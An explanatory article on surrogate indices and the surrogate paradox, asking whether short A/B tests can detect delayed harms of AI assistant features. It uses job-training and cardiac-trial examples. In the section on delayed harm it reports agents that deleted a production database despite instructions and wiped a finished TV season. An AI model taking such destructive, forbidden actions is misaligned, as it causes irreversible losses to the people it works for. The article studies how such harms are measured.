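# Surrogate indices and the surrogate paradox for delayed harms of AI features

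## Why long-term harms are judged from short-term measurements

A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome from short-term measurements. Economists and technology companies use it to judge a change before its full effects appear. For example, a company that tests a new AI feature for two weeks can use what users did in that time to estimate how many will still use the product in a year, or how well they will be working by then. The surrogate paradox occurs when a change improves a short-term measurement that generally goes with better long-term outcomes, yet makes the long-term outcome worse. An estimate based on that measurement would be wrong about even the direction of the effect. Both ideas grew out of medical statistics and matter most for harms that take longer to appear than a test lasts.

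### Two weeks to judge a permanent change

Online companies judge many product changes by A/B test, which assigns users at random to two groups, or arms. One arm gets the change, called the treatment, and the other, the control arm, keeps the existing product. Because assignment is random, the arms are alike on average in everything else, including how much users already liked the product. If the arms later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference.

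The treatment effect is the average difference a treatment makes to an outcome, Y. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) writes it as τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a user's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the same user's outcome without it, and E denotes the average over users. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but the average in each arm of a randomised test estimates the average of one of them. Y can be almost anything, from the number of messages a user sends to whether the user ever comes back, but the event has to happen and be noticed within the measurement window, the period during which the test records what happens to its users.

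That window is usually short. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a daylong workshop. Social media platforms can sometimes finish in less than a week, whereas a travel site has to wait longer for enough people to book. The paper also quotes an earlier estimate that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. That estimate comes from *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), written by experimenters from thirteen organisations including Google, Microsoft and Netflix.

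Platforms have practical reasons to keep experiments short. Those with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and these experiments compete for the same users. A longer test also means maintaining two versions of the product and, if the new version is better, withholding it from the control group. According to Sigerson and colleagues, participants all agreed that platforms care most about results they track quarterly or yearly, and that tests long enough to observe those results directly would be infeasible. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more, and Facebook ran one on notifications for over a year. But teams often revise the feature during the test, so a long experiment may measure several versions.

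Companies intend most of these changes to last, but they decide whether to launch them based on short tests. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) start from this mismatch in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, using data from the messaging platform WeChat. The mismatch matters because early and late effects can differ. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the simple example of a company that raises its prices. Revenue will probably rise at first and then fall over time because customers leave.

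The company cannot wait for the outcome (the long-term result that matters), so it uses proxies, which are short-term measurements that may carry information about the outcome. A surrogate is a proxy, or a set of proxies, that the company uses in place of the outcome to judge a treatment. The standard problem at the workshop was to use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues note that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change is to the language model or to its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation.

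### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem long before software companies did. The National Academies' *Historical Review of the Biomarker–Surrogate Endpoint Literature* traces the practice to a 1963 statistics textbook, in which Mainland discussed replacing variables that are difficult to observe with ones that are easy to observe. The term "surrogate endpoint" appeared in rheumatology in 1983.

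The outcomes that matter in medicine are how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", in the words of the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a guide from the US drug regulator. Some of these take years to observe. In a cancer trial, most patients in both arms may survive the first months, which leaves few deaths to compare, so researchers measure whether tumours shrink. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists several measures based on tumour burden. For diabetes it lists haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months, which researchers can use instead of waiting a long time for complications and deaths. Between 2010 and 2012 the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate measure. According to *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), surrogates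 are attractive because they make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper, and get treatments to patients sooner.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of when a measurement can replace the outcome. He defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. Suppose that a trial compares a new diabetes drug with a placebo, and that the outcome of interest is kidney failure. Blood glucose is a surrogate only if the drug must change the risk of kidney failure whenever it changes glucose, and must leave that risk unchanged whenever it has no effect on glucose.

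This requires much more than correlation. Glucose could predict kidney failure very well and still not qualify, because the drug might damage the kidneys through a mechanism that doesn't affect glucose. Prentice therefore required, in Weir and Taylor's summary, that the surrogate capture all of the outcome's dependence on the treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice. One difficulty is that checking the requirement takes data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome in the same people, and researchers use surrogates when they lack outcome data.

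Medicine's best surrogates are trusted because researchers in many trials did wait for the long-term outcome. The FDA gives the example of blood pressure. Many trials of different drugs found that lowering systolic pressure reduced the risk of stroke, so a new trial can now measure pressure alone. The FDA also removes a surrogate from its table for a particular use if it approved a drug early based on that surrogate and later trials fail to find the expected benefit. A software company can build a similar record for an outcome such as whether users stay, which it observes in millions of people, but it often can't do the same for harms.

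### Three kinds of delayed harm

Some harms are common but slow. A programmer who hands all debugging to an assistant may gradually lose the ability to debug, and a student may come to depend on help with every essay. Nearly everyone changes a little over months, but the first two weeks may show only higher output. Something similar happened when Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, in an experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Users put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, and only gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The obstacle to detecting this sort of harm is time. With a million users in each arm, even a small average decline would stand out once it had occurred, so a longer test would find it if the company measured the right thing. For skill, that means testing how people perform without the assistant, which ordinary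 usage data doesn't measure.

Other harms are rare but quickly visible. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classes the event as a real loss of data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a more recent case, in which an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season. A short test can miss such failures because it includes too few cases, even though each failure is obvious soon after it happens. The registry holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, including some demonstrations by researchers that harmed no customers. It covers only public incidents, so the count can't be converted into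 a rate per user, but it gives a sense of how thinly known incidents are spread over several years and many products. Once a feature has launched, complaints about such failures arrive fast, and the company can withdraw the feature before many more users are harmed.

The hardest harms to test for are rare and discovered late. For example, an agent tidying a shared drive might delete a folder of tax records that the owner opens once a year. The harm happens immediately, but nobody notices until the next tax return. If the owner's backups go back only 30 days, that is too late to recover the folder.

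The limited evidence on how long AI failures stay hidden suggests delays longer than many tests. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented 22 failures in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. Each went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator reported normal operation. In one incident, a component could not find a file it needed and ran without its filter for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the log. Roughly 70 percent of the failures were discovered when a person noticed something wrong in the system's output. The study covers one system with one human operator and leaves out any failure still hidden when it ended, so the longest delays are probably missing.

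*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses a wider and looser sample. It sorts incidents by whether an alert fires within minutes, someone discovers the problem within hours or days, or an audit, complaint or manual review reveals it only weeks to months later. Of the 36 incidents that Bajaj could verify from public sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, 53 percent belonged to the slowest group. The sample is small, and incidents reach the courts because they did documented harm. The figure shows that late discovery happens repeatedly, but it does not give the share of all AI failures that surface late.

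### An assistant that stops asking

In a hypothetical example, a company offers an AI assistant that works directly on users' files. The assistant currently asks for confirmation before it deletes, moves or overwrites anything. The company builds a feature that lets the assistant act without asking, and tests the feature for 14 days with one million users in each arm.

Real products have moved in this direction. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for several subscription plans. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so users no longer have to approve every step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 percent of requests, and that team and enterprise customers who adopted the new mode shipped about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Among sessions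 that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 2.4 percent of those with the automated check and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. This evidence favours the new mode, but it is weaker than an A/B test because users were not assigned to the two modes at random. There is no such data for the invented feature, whose harm is assumed in order to see whether a test would reveal it.

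We assume that the assistant causes 10 irreversible data losses per million users a year without the feature and 20 with it. We also assume that half of the losses in each arm are discovered more than 90 days after they happen.

Over the 14-day test, the expected number of losses is 10 × 14/365, or about 0.4, in the control arm and about 0.8 in the arm with the feature. If losses occur independently across users, the arm with the feature has about a 46 percent chance of recording no losses during the test.

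The company knows of even fewer losses when it decides, because half of them take more than 90 days to surface. Even if users noticed the other half immediately, the expected number of known losses would be only about 0.2 and 0.4. These figures are too high, because some of those losses will take weeks to surface, and a loss on day 13 leaves one day to discover it. The last row of the table instead assumes that the discoveries made within 90 days are spread evenly over that period.

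| Expected number of irreversible losses, one million users per arm | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Over a full year | 10 | 20 |
| During the 14-day test | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Known by day 14, if users notice the faster half at once | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Known by day 14, if discoveries of the faster half are spread over 90 days | 0.015 | 0.030 |

Under the assumption in the last row, about 96 out of 100 such tests would end with no known losses in either arm. Yet if the company then launched the feature to 100 million users, the feature would cause about 1,000 additional irreversible losses a year, and half the people affected would not find out for more than three months.

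On day 14 the company also has data on how many tasks users finished, how often they came back, how often they reversed something the assistant had done, and what they complained about. Several of these measurements may well look better with the feature, because it interrupts users less. Could anything measured in those 14 days have shown that the rate of irreversible losses had doubled?

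## How a surrogate index is built and what it assumes

A surrogate index combines the measurements from those 14 days into one forecast, weighting each measurement by how well it predicted the outcome among earlier users. Data losses that affect 20 users in a million a year are hard to forecast this way. The method is easier to follow with an outcome that every user has, such as the number of useful tasks they complete with the assistant per week in months 2 to 6. On day 14 the company doesn't yet have that number for anyone in the test, but it does for people who used the assistant a year earlier.

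### Two samples and one prediction

Athey and colleagues combine two samples. For users in the test, the experimental sample records which arm they are in (W, which is 1 with the feature and 0 without), what they did during the two weeks (the surrogates, S), and what they were like beforehand (X, for example how often they used the assistant last month), but not the outcome, Y. The historical sample covers earlier users and includes S, X and Y, but not W.

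| | Treatment (W) | Surrogates (S) | Earlier characteristics (X) | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental sample | known | known | known | missing |
| Historical sample | missing | known | known | known |

The company first uses the historical sample to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the surrogates and the earlier characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The model estimates the average outcome among historical users who had surrogates s and characteristics x. The company then applies the model to every user in the test, and each user's predicted outcome is their surrogate index. To estimate the long-term effect, the company subtracts the average index in the control arm from the average index in the treatment arm.

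If the model is linear, the calculation needs only averages. Random assignment makes the arms alike in X, so X drops out and leaves

estimated effect = γ × (S̄₁ − S̄₀)

where S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the average surrogates in the two arms and γ is the weight that the historical regression gives to each surrogate. With several surrogates, the company multiplies each change by its own weight and adds up the results.

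Suppose that the feature raises tasks finished per week by 0.4 and actions undone by users per week by 0.02. In the historical data, among users who undid the same number of actions, those who finished one more task per week in the first two weeks completed 0.5 more useful tasks per week in months 2 to 6. One more undone action per week was associated with 6 fewer useful tasks per week, perhaps because people who have to repair the assistant's work stop using it.

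| Surrogate | Change caused by the feature | Weight from the historical data | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished per week | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Actions undone per week | +0.02 | −6 | −0.12 |
| Predicted effect on useful tasks per week | | | +0.08 |

The index predicts a small long-term gain of 0.08 useful tasks per week. Without it, the team would have to argue about whether 0.4 more tasks make up for 0.02 more undone actions. The weights come from data rather than from someone's sense of which measurement matters more, which Athey and colleagues see as a main attraction of the method.

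Practitioners also use "surrogate index" more loosely. Participants at the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe used it for almost any formula that turns short-term effects into a long-term estimate. The simplest is an autosurrogate, which is the short-term effect on the outcome metric itself, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor.

Instead of predicting outcomes for the users in the test, the company can reweight the historical users to resemble the treatment arm, reweight them again to resemble the control arm, and compare their actual outcomes under the two sets of weights. A combined estimator uses both prediction and reweighting, and with enough data it gives the right answer if either model is correct. In *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, Chen and Ritzwoller (2022) worked out how precise such estimators can be and corrected an error in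 an earlier version of the surrogate index paper. In simulations based on an anti-poverty programme, their combined estimators were more accurate than some that rely on prediction alone. They also list early uses of the method, including studies of how free tuition affects college completion and how changes to Twitter affected engagement. All these estimators depend on the same assumptions about the data, so agreement between them gives some reassurance about the fitted models but not about those assumptions.

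### The three assumptions

The estimate equals the true long-term effect if three conditions hold. The first is random assignment, or at least assignment that depends only on the characteristics in X. An A/B test guarantees this by design.

The surrogacy assumption is Prentice's requirement applied to the whole set of surrogates. Once the company knows a user's surrogates and earlier characteristics, also knowing the user's arm must not help it predict the outcome. This is written W ⊥ Y | S, X, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The assumption fails if the feature has a direct effect, which is an effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogates. For example, users who no longer review each action might slowly lose track of how their files are organised, and so get less out of the assistant by month 4. If this does not affect how many tasks they finish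 or undo in the first two weeks, the index will not reflect the harm.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can also fail when there is no direct effect. Enthusiastic users finish many tasks both early on and later, which makes enthusiasm a confounder, a hidden cause of both. Part of the weight of 0.5 therefore reflects enthusiasm rather than an effect of finishing early tasks. A feature that gets lukewarm users to finish more tasks doesn't make them enthusiasts, so multiplying their extra tasks by 0.5 overstates the long-term gain.

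The comparability assumption requires the link between surrogates and outcome to be the same in the historical data as in the new experiment. According to Athey and colleagues, earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. The assumption would fail if last year's users were mostly programmers, this year's were mostly office workers, and the characteristics in X did not capture the difference. The historical sample must also include users with every combination of surrogates and characteristics that occurs in the test. If the feature leads some people to finish 300 tasks a week and nobody in the historical sample did, the model has to extrapolate.

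The method also assumes that each surrogate measures the same thing in both samples, which is doubtful for the assistant in the example. When the assistant asked for confirmation, users refused its worst proposals before anything happened, so they undid only actions they had approved and then regretted. With the feature, they also undo actions they would never have approved. Both cases produce the same log entry, but there is no particular reason to expect its weight to stay at −6.

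Neither surrogacy nor comparability can be checked with the two samples alone. As in medicine, testing surrogacy requires data on treatment and outcome for the same people, and neither sample has both. Two worlds could be identical except that in one, the feature also has a direct effect that lowers the outcome by 0.15. On day 14 the company would have the same data in both worlds and compute the same +0.08. Checking comparability requires outcomes from the experiment, which the experimental sample lacks. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in data of this form.

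### Why several surrogates are safer than one

Since the company cannot test surrogacy, it has to make the assumption as plausible as possible, usually by measuring more of the routes by which the treatment could affect the outcome. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company predicts purchases using clicks on an advertisement as its only surrogate. Its historical data come from informative advertisements, where people who clicked tended to be interested in the item and often bought it. The company then tests a clickbait advertisement. Clicks rise, so the index predicts more purchases, although nobody has become more interested in buying.

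Adding the time that people spend on the website reduces the error, because people who click on an informative advertisement tend to stay and look around, whereas people who fall for clickbait are likely to leave quickly. Athey and colleagues compare this with teaching to the test, where a programme that coaches pupils for one exam will struggle more to raise their scores on several different ones. Using a single surrogate also makes the surrogate paradox more likely.

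Adding surrogates helps only if they cover routes to the outcome that the existing ones miss. For example, a short exercise done without the assistant could reveal lost skill, which more measures of how much people use the assistant would miss.

### How large the error is when an assumption fails

Athey and colleagues also derive two formulas for the index's error, one for when surrogacy fails and one for when comparability fails. Both use the surrogate score, ρ(S, X), which is the probability that a user was in the treatment arm given the user's surrogates and earlier characteristics. The probability given the earlier characteristics alone is ρ(X), which is 0.5 in a test that splits users evenly.

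If surrogacy fails and comparability holds, then

true effect − index estimate = E[ {μ(S, 1, X) − μ(S, 0, X)} × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

Here μ(S, 1, X) is the expected outcome for a user in the treatment arm with surrogates S and characteristics X, and μ(S, 0, X) is the expected outcome for a matching user in the control arm. The expression in curly brackets is the direct effect, or more exactly the difference that remains between the arms among users with the same surrogates. When the treatment explains little of the outcome beyond what the surrogates explain, this factor is small and so is the error.

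The fraction measures how poorly the surrogates separate the arms. Users differ from one another by far more than 0.4 tasks a week, so it is very hard to tell which arm a user was in from their tasks and undone actions. Knowing these might move the probability from 50 to 51 percent. The fraction is then 0.51 × 0.49 / 0.25, or almost exactly 1, so the estimate omits nearly all of the direct effect. With a direct effect of −0.15, the true effect is about 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07 useful tasks per week, and the company would launch a feature that makes users slightly worse off.

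If the surrogates instead identified each user's arm with 90 percent confidence, the fraction would be 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.36. The error would shrink to about −0.05, and the true effect would be about +0.03. The error shrinks because the formula still assumes comparability. Under that assumption, historical users whose surrogates resemble those of the treatment arm must also have had worse outcomes, so the prediction already includes part of the harm.

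If comparability fails and surrogacy holds, the error is

true effect − index estimate = E[ {μ_E(S, X) − μ_H(S, X)} × (ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

where μ_E is the expected outcome in the experiment and μ_H is the expected outcome in the historical data, for the same surrogates and characteristics. The curly brackets contain the gap between the two. The fraction is positive for surrogate values that are more common in the treatment arm and negative for values that are more common in the control arm. Multiplying the two and averaging gives the average gap in the treatment arm minus the average gap in the control arm.

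Some failures of comparability therefore cause no error. If every user completes one fewer useful task this year than last, whatever their surrogates, the gap is the same in both arms and cancels. The error is also zero if the feature does not change the surrogates. If it does change them, a change in the weights can cause an error. Suppose a rival assistant has appeared since last year, and an extra task in the first two weeks now goes with only 0.2 more useful tasks later, in both arms, instead of 0.5. The error is then (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = −0.12, and the true effect is −0.04.

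Both assumptions are likely to fail for an entirely new feature. Nobody in the historical data had the feature, so the historical link between surrogates and outcome will at best match the link in the control arm. If it does, and the direct effect is the same for everyone, the two errors sum to the direct effect. In the example, the index would be wrong by the full −0.15, no matter how well the surrogates separated the arms.

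Even then, the index estimates the feature's effect on a weighted combination of short-term measurements, with weights chosen to predict the outcome in past data. This estimate may still summarize a two-week test better than any single metric.

### A test on nine years of job-training data

To test the method, researchers need an experiment that ran long enough for them to observe the outcome. Athey and colleagues used Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. The research organisation MDRC evaluated it with a randomised trial in the late 1980s, and later researchers followed the participants' employment for nine years (36 quarters).

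Athey and colleagues treated Riverside county as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and set its long-term outcomes aside. Their historical sample was 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. These people had also taken part in the trial, but the analysis ignored which of them had been in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt over the first few quarters, and the outcome was the average employment rate over all 36 quarters.

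The programme raised that rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The table compares this benchmark with the surrogate index and a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will continue. The naive estimate is an autosurrogate with a conversion factor of 1.

| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index, percentage points (standard error) | Naive estimate, percentage points (standard error) |
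|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 (0.3) | 4.9 (1.3) |
| 3 | 4.2 (0.4) | 10.4 (1.1) |
| 6 | 6.1 (0.6) | 11.7 (1.0) |
| 12 | 6.5 (0.7) | 10.8 (1.0) |
| Benchmark after 36 quarters | 6.4 (1.2) | 6.4 (1.2) |

After six quarters, seven and a half years before the outcome was complete, the index was very close to the benchmark. The naive estimate was almost twice the benchmark, because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The naive estimate took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the benchmark. Results for earnings were similar. The programme raised average quarterly earnings by $249. After six quarters, the index predicted $239 and the naive estimate was $327.

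With only one quarter of data, however, the index missed more than four-fifths of the effect. Because long-term outcomes are available for Riverside, Athey and colleagues could test surrogacy directly by checking whether the programme still predicted long-term employment among people with the same surrogates. With one quarter of surrogates, the programme was still associated with a 5.2-point higher employment rate. Adding this to the index's estimate of 1.1 points gives 6.3, almost exactly the benchmark, as the bias formula would suggest when surrogates differ little between the treatment and control groups. With six quarters of surrogates, the remaining difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

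The comparability assumption did not hold when tested. With six quarters of surrogates, long-term employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among otherwise similar people in the other counties, a difference too large to be chance. The estimate was still accurate, plausibly because this test measures a uniform shift between the samples, which cancels when the index subtracts one arm from the other.

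GAIN is good evidence that the method can work, but it was a favourable case. The surrogates included early values of the outcome itself, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the 36-quarter average that the index predicted. All four counties ran versions of the same programme in the same state and period. A company that uses finished tasks to predict skill loss has none of these advantages.

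Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later studies can reuse them. Their earlier analysis, from 2019, gives some support for this, because an index they fitted in Riverside correctly ranked the programme's effects on earnings in the other counties. But as *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out, showing that an index will be accurate in the next experiment takes a record of many experiments rather than one accurate prediction.

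### Why the interval is too narrow

In the method's best-known result, the index reduced the standard error by 35 percent compared with waiting nine years for the outcome. That figure comes from the 2019 version, which fitted the index on Riverside's own treatment group instead of on the other counties and reduced the standard error from 1.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The estimates in the 2025 version imply a larger reduction, from 1.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

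A prediction of the outcome can give a more precise estimate than the outcome itself. Over nine years, people gain and lose jobs for many reasons unrelated to the programme, such as illness or a factory closing, which makes the observed outcomes noisy. The index excludes most of this noise because it contains only the part of the outcome that early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predict.

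This is a gain if surrogacy holds, because everything the index leaves out is unrelated to the treatment. If surrogacy fails, the index also leaves out the treatment's direct effect. The standard error does not reflect this loss, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary across new samples of users, and the index would omit the direct effect in every sample.

In the GAIN estimates, the index built from one quarter of data had the smallest standard error in the table but was the furthest from the benchmark. Its 95 percent interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, while the benchmark's ran from about 4 to 8.8. In one simulation in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) where surrogacy failed, the interval contained the true effect in only about 3 percent of runs.

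Adding users narrows the confidence interval but does not remove bias from the estimate. Suppose the predicted outcome in the assistant test has a standard deviation of 3 tasks a week across users. With a million users in each arm, the 95 percent interval around +0.08 runs from about 0.07 to 0.09. If the direct effect is −0.15, the true effect is −0.07, far outside that interval.

A company can widen the interval to allow for failures of surrogacy, but it has to decide how large a failure to allow for. If comparability holds, the direct effect is no larger than some limit c in either direction, and the surrogates differ little between the arms, then the true effect lies within c of the index estimate. With an estimate of 0.08 and c = 0.15, the range is −0.07 to +0.23, before allowing for sampling error. The company could tell whether the feature helps or harms only if c were below 0.08, and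 the two samples can't justify such a limit.

Without a limit on how far the assumptions can fail, the range of possible effects may be too wide to use. Athey and colleagues calculated that, without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of GAIN data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points. Without the comparability assumption, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. The conventional interval around the index was about 5 to 7 points, so most of its apparent precision came from the assumptions.

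### Confounded histories and treatments that continue

Several extensions replace surrogacy with other assumptions. Some handle hidden confounders in historical data that record who had the treatment. For example, the company might have offered acting without confirmation as an optional setting for a year. It would then know the long-term outcomes of people with and without the setting, but those who switched it on were probably already more experienced.

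*Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (Imbens, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) uses the order of the short-term measurements to correct for such a difference. The method divides the measurements into early, middle and late groups, and assumes that the early ones affect the late ones and the outcome only through the middle ones. Experience, the hidden factor, affects all three groups. The method uses the early measurements to find a function of the middle and late measurements that depends on experience in the same way as the outcome does. Comparing the average of this function between the arms of the experiment then gives the long-term effect. The correction doesn't work if experience has too little effect on the early or late measurements.

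They tested the method on the GAIN data by deliberately creating a confounder. San Diego served as the experiment and Riverside as the historical sample. They removed people from the Riverside data so that education became related to who was in the programme, then deleted education from both datasets. They then predicted the effect on employment in quarter 20 from the first six quarters. Their most accurate estimator reduced the average error by 68 to 95 percent relative to a simple comparison of participants and non-participants in the confounded data. An earlier method that corrects only for short-term confounding reduced it by at most 40 percent. The good results depended on a technique that keeps the fitted function from taking extreme values. Without it, average errors were sometimes several times larger than those of the simple comparison.

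*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the idea of using proxies for hidden confounders to historical data that do not record the treatment.

Another problem arises when the treatment continues after the test. Unlike job training, which ends, a new AI feature stays in the product, so users in month 4 are affected by still having it as well as by having had it during the test. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that the ordinary index captures only the effect of treatment up to when the surrogates are measured. For the assistant, it would estimate how users fare in months 2 to 6 if they have the feature for two weeks and then lose it. That estimate largely omits harm that builds up with continued use, even if the surrogates capture everything that happened during the test.

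Their alternative needs no historical sample. It uses the experiment to estimate, for each arm, how a user's current state affects the outcome and the user's state in the next period. It then applies these estimates repeatedly to project the effect of permanent treatment, a calculation they take from reinforcement learning. In a simulated streaming service, where the state was how long a subscriber had stayed, the true effect grew with the length of treatment. The new method tracked this effect closely using two periods of data. The ordinary index, given the same short experiment, returned the effect of a single period every time.

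Huang and colleagues project effects forward in a similar way and tested their method on two long WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users. They predicted the later effects using only the early data from each experiment, then compared the predictions with what happened. The bias was 59.8 percent lower on average than with two standard forecasts, one of which assumes that the early effect stays constant.

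These projections depend on different assumptions that are also demanding. Tran and colleagues assume that the recorded state includes everything about a user that matters for what happens next, and that the effect of treatment on each step stays the same over time. When they hid a relevant part of the state in their simulation, the estimates became severely biased and understated the effect. A user's skill is part of the state. If the company records only finished tasks and undone actions, the projection will carry the early gain in tasks forward and leave out the skill that users are losing.

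## How a treatment can improve the proxy and harm the outcome

If the lost skill outweighs the gain in finished tasks, the result is a surrogate paradox. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, formally defined the paradox as a case where a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. All three effects are averages over the population. Later papers often require only that the surrogate be associated with better outcomes, not that it cause them. This looser definition is closer to what a company faces, because its historical data show which users did well later but not why.

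Most surrogate failures are milder than the surrogate paradox. For example, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab reduced visible plaque in the brain, but *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) reports that later results showed no effect on how patients fared. This would have been a case of the surrogate paradox only if the drug had left patients worse off.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

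The best-known case comes from cardiology. Many people who survive a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, which often begins with a disordered heart rhythm, and several drugs suppress them. A correlation and a plausible mechanism therefore supported using the beats as a surrogate for sudden death, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives.

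The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). Before randomisation, the investigators tried patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable heart recorder to check whether the extra beats subsided. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75 percent). The investigators randomised only these patients, to an active drug or a placebo.

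This design tested the surrogate under favorable conditions, because the only patients who went on to receive a drug were those whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. A failure to suppress extra beats therefore could not explain a bad result.

Patients on encainide or flecainide died more than twice as often as those on placebo. The table gives the final count for these two drugs, after an average of ten months.

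| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators had already stopped this part of the trial in 1989, when 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

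Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so counting them would not have revealed the danger. The investigators could not explain why the drugs killed people. They could detect the harm within months because death was common among these patients, even on placebo.

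Doctors had been prescribing such drugs before the trial. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate of more than 50,000 deaths from one of them. No trial counted those deaths, so the estimate is far less certain than the trial's own figure.

### Why passing a formal test is not enough

By 2007 statisticians had proposed several strict definitions of a good surrogate. A statistical surrogate meets Prentice's requirement, which the surrogacy assumption extends to sets of surrogates. With a principal surrogate, the treatment cannot change a person's outcome unless it changes that person's surrogate. With a strong surrogate, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur under all three definitions.

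Their example, which Yin and colleagues reproduce, is a hypothetical heart drug. A hidden trait divides patients into two groups. The drug affects survival only by changing whether a patient has arrhythmia, so being free of arrhythmia is a strong surrogate.

| | Group A (30% of patients) | Group B (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Free of arrhythmia without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Free of arrhythmia with the drug | 79% | 99% |
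| Survive if free of arrhythmia | 98% | 99% |
| Survive if not free of arrhythmia | 0% | 98% |

The drug raises the share of all patients who are free of arrhythmia by 62 percentage points, and being free of arrhythmia raises the chance of survival by 30 points on average. Yet the drug lowers survival from 97.4 to 92.5 percent, because it prevents arrhythmia mainly in group B, where arrhythmia hardly affects survival, and causes some arrhythmia in group A, where arrhythmia is always fatal.

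Among patients not given the drug, the survival rate is only 0.9 percentage points higher for those without arrhythmia than for those with it, because nearly all the patients with arrhythmia belong to group B. A surrogate index fitted to these patients would predict that the drug raises survival by about 0.6 points, but the drug lowers it by 4.9 points.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises three other ways the paradox can arise, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described in 2013. The treatment can have a direct effect on the outcome that opposes its effect through the surrogate. A confounder can affect both the surrogate and the outcome. The treatment can also change the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome in others.

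### A harmful direct effect

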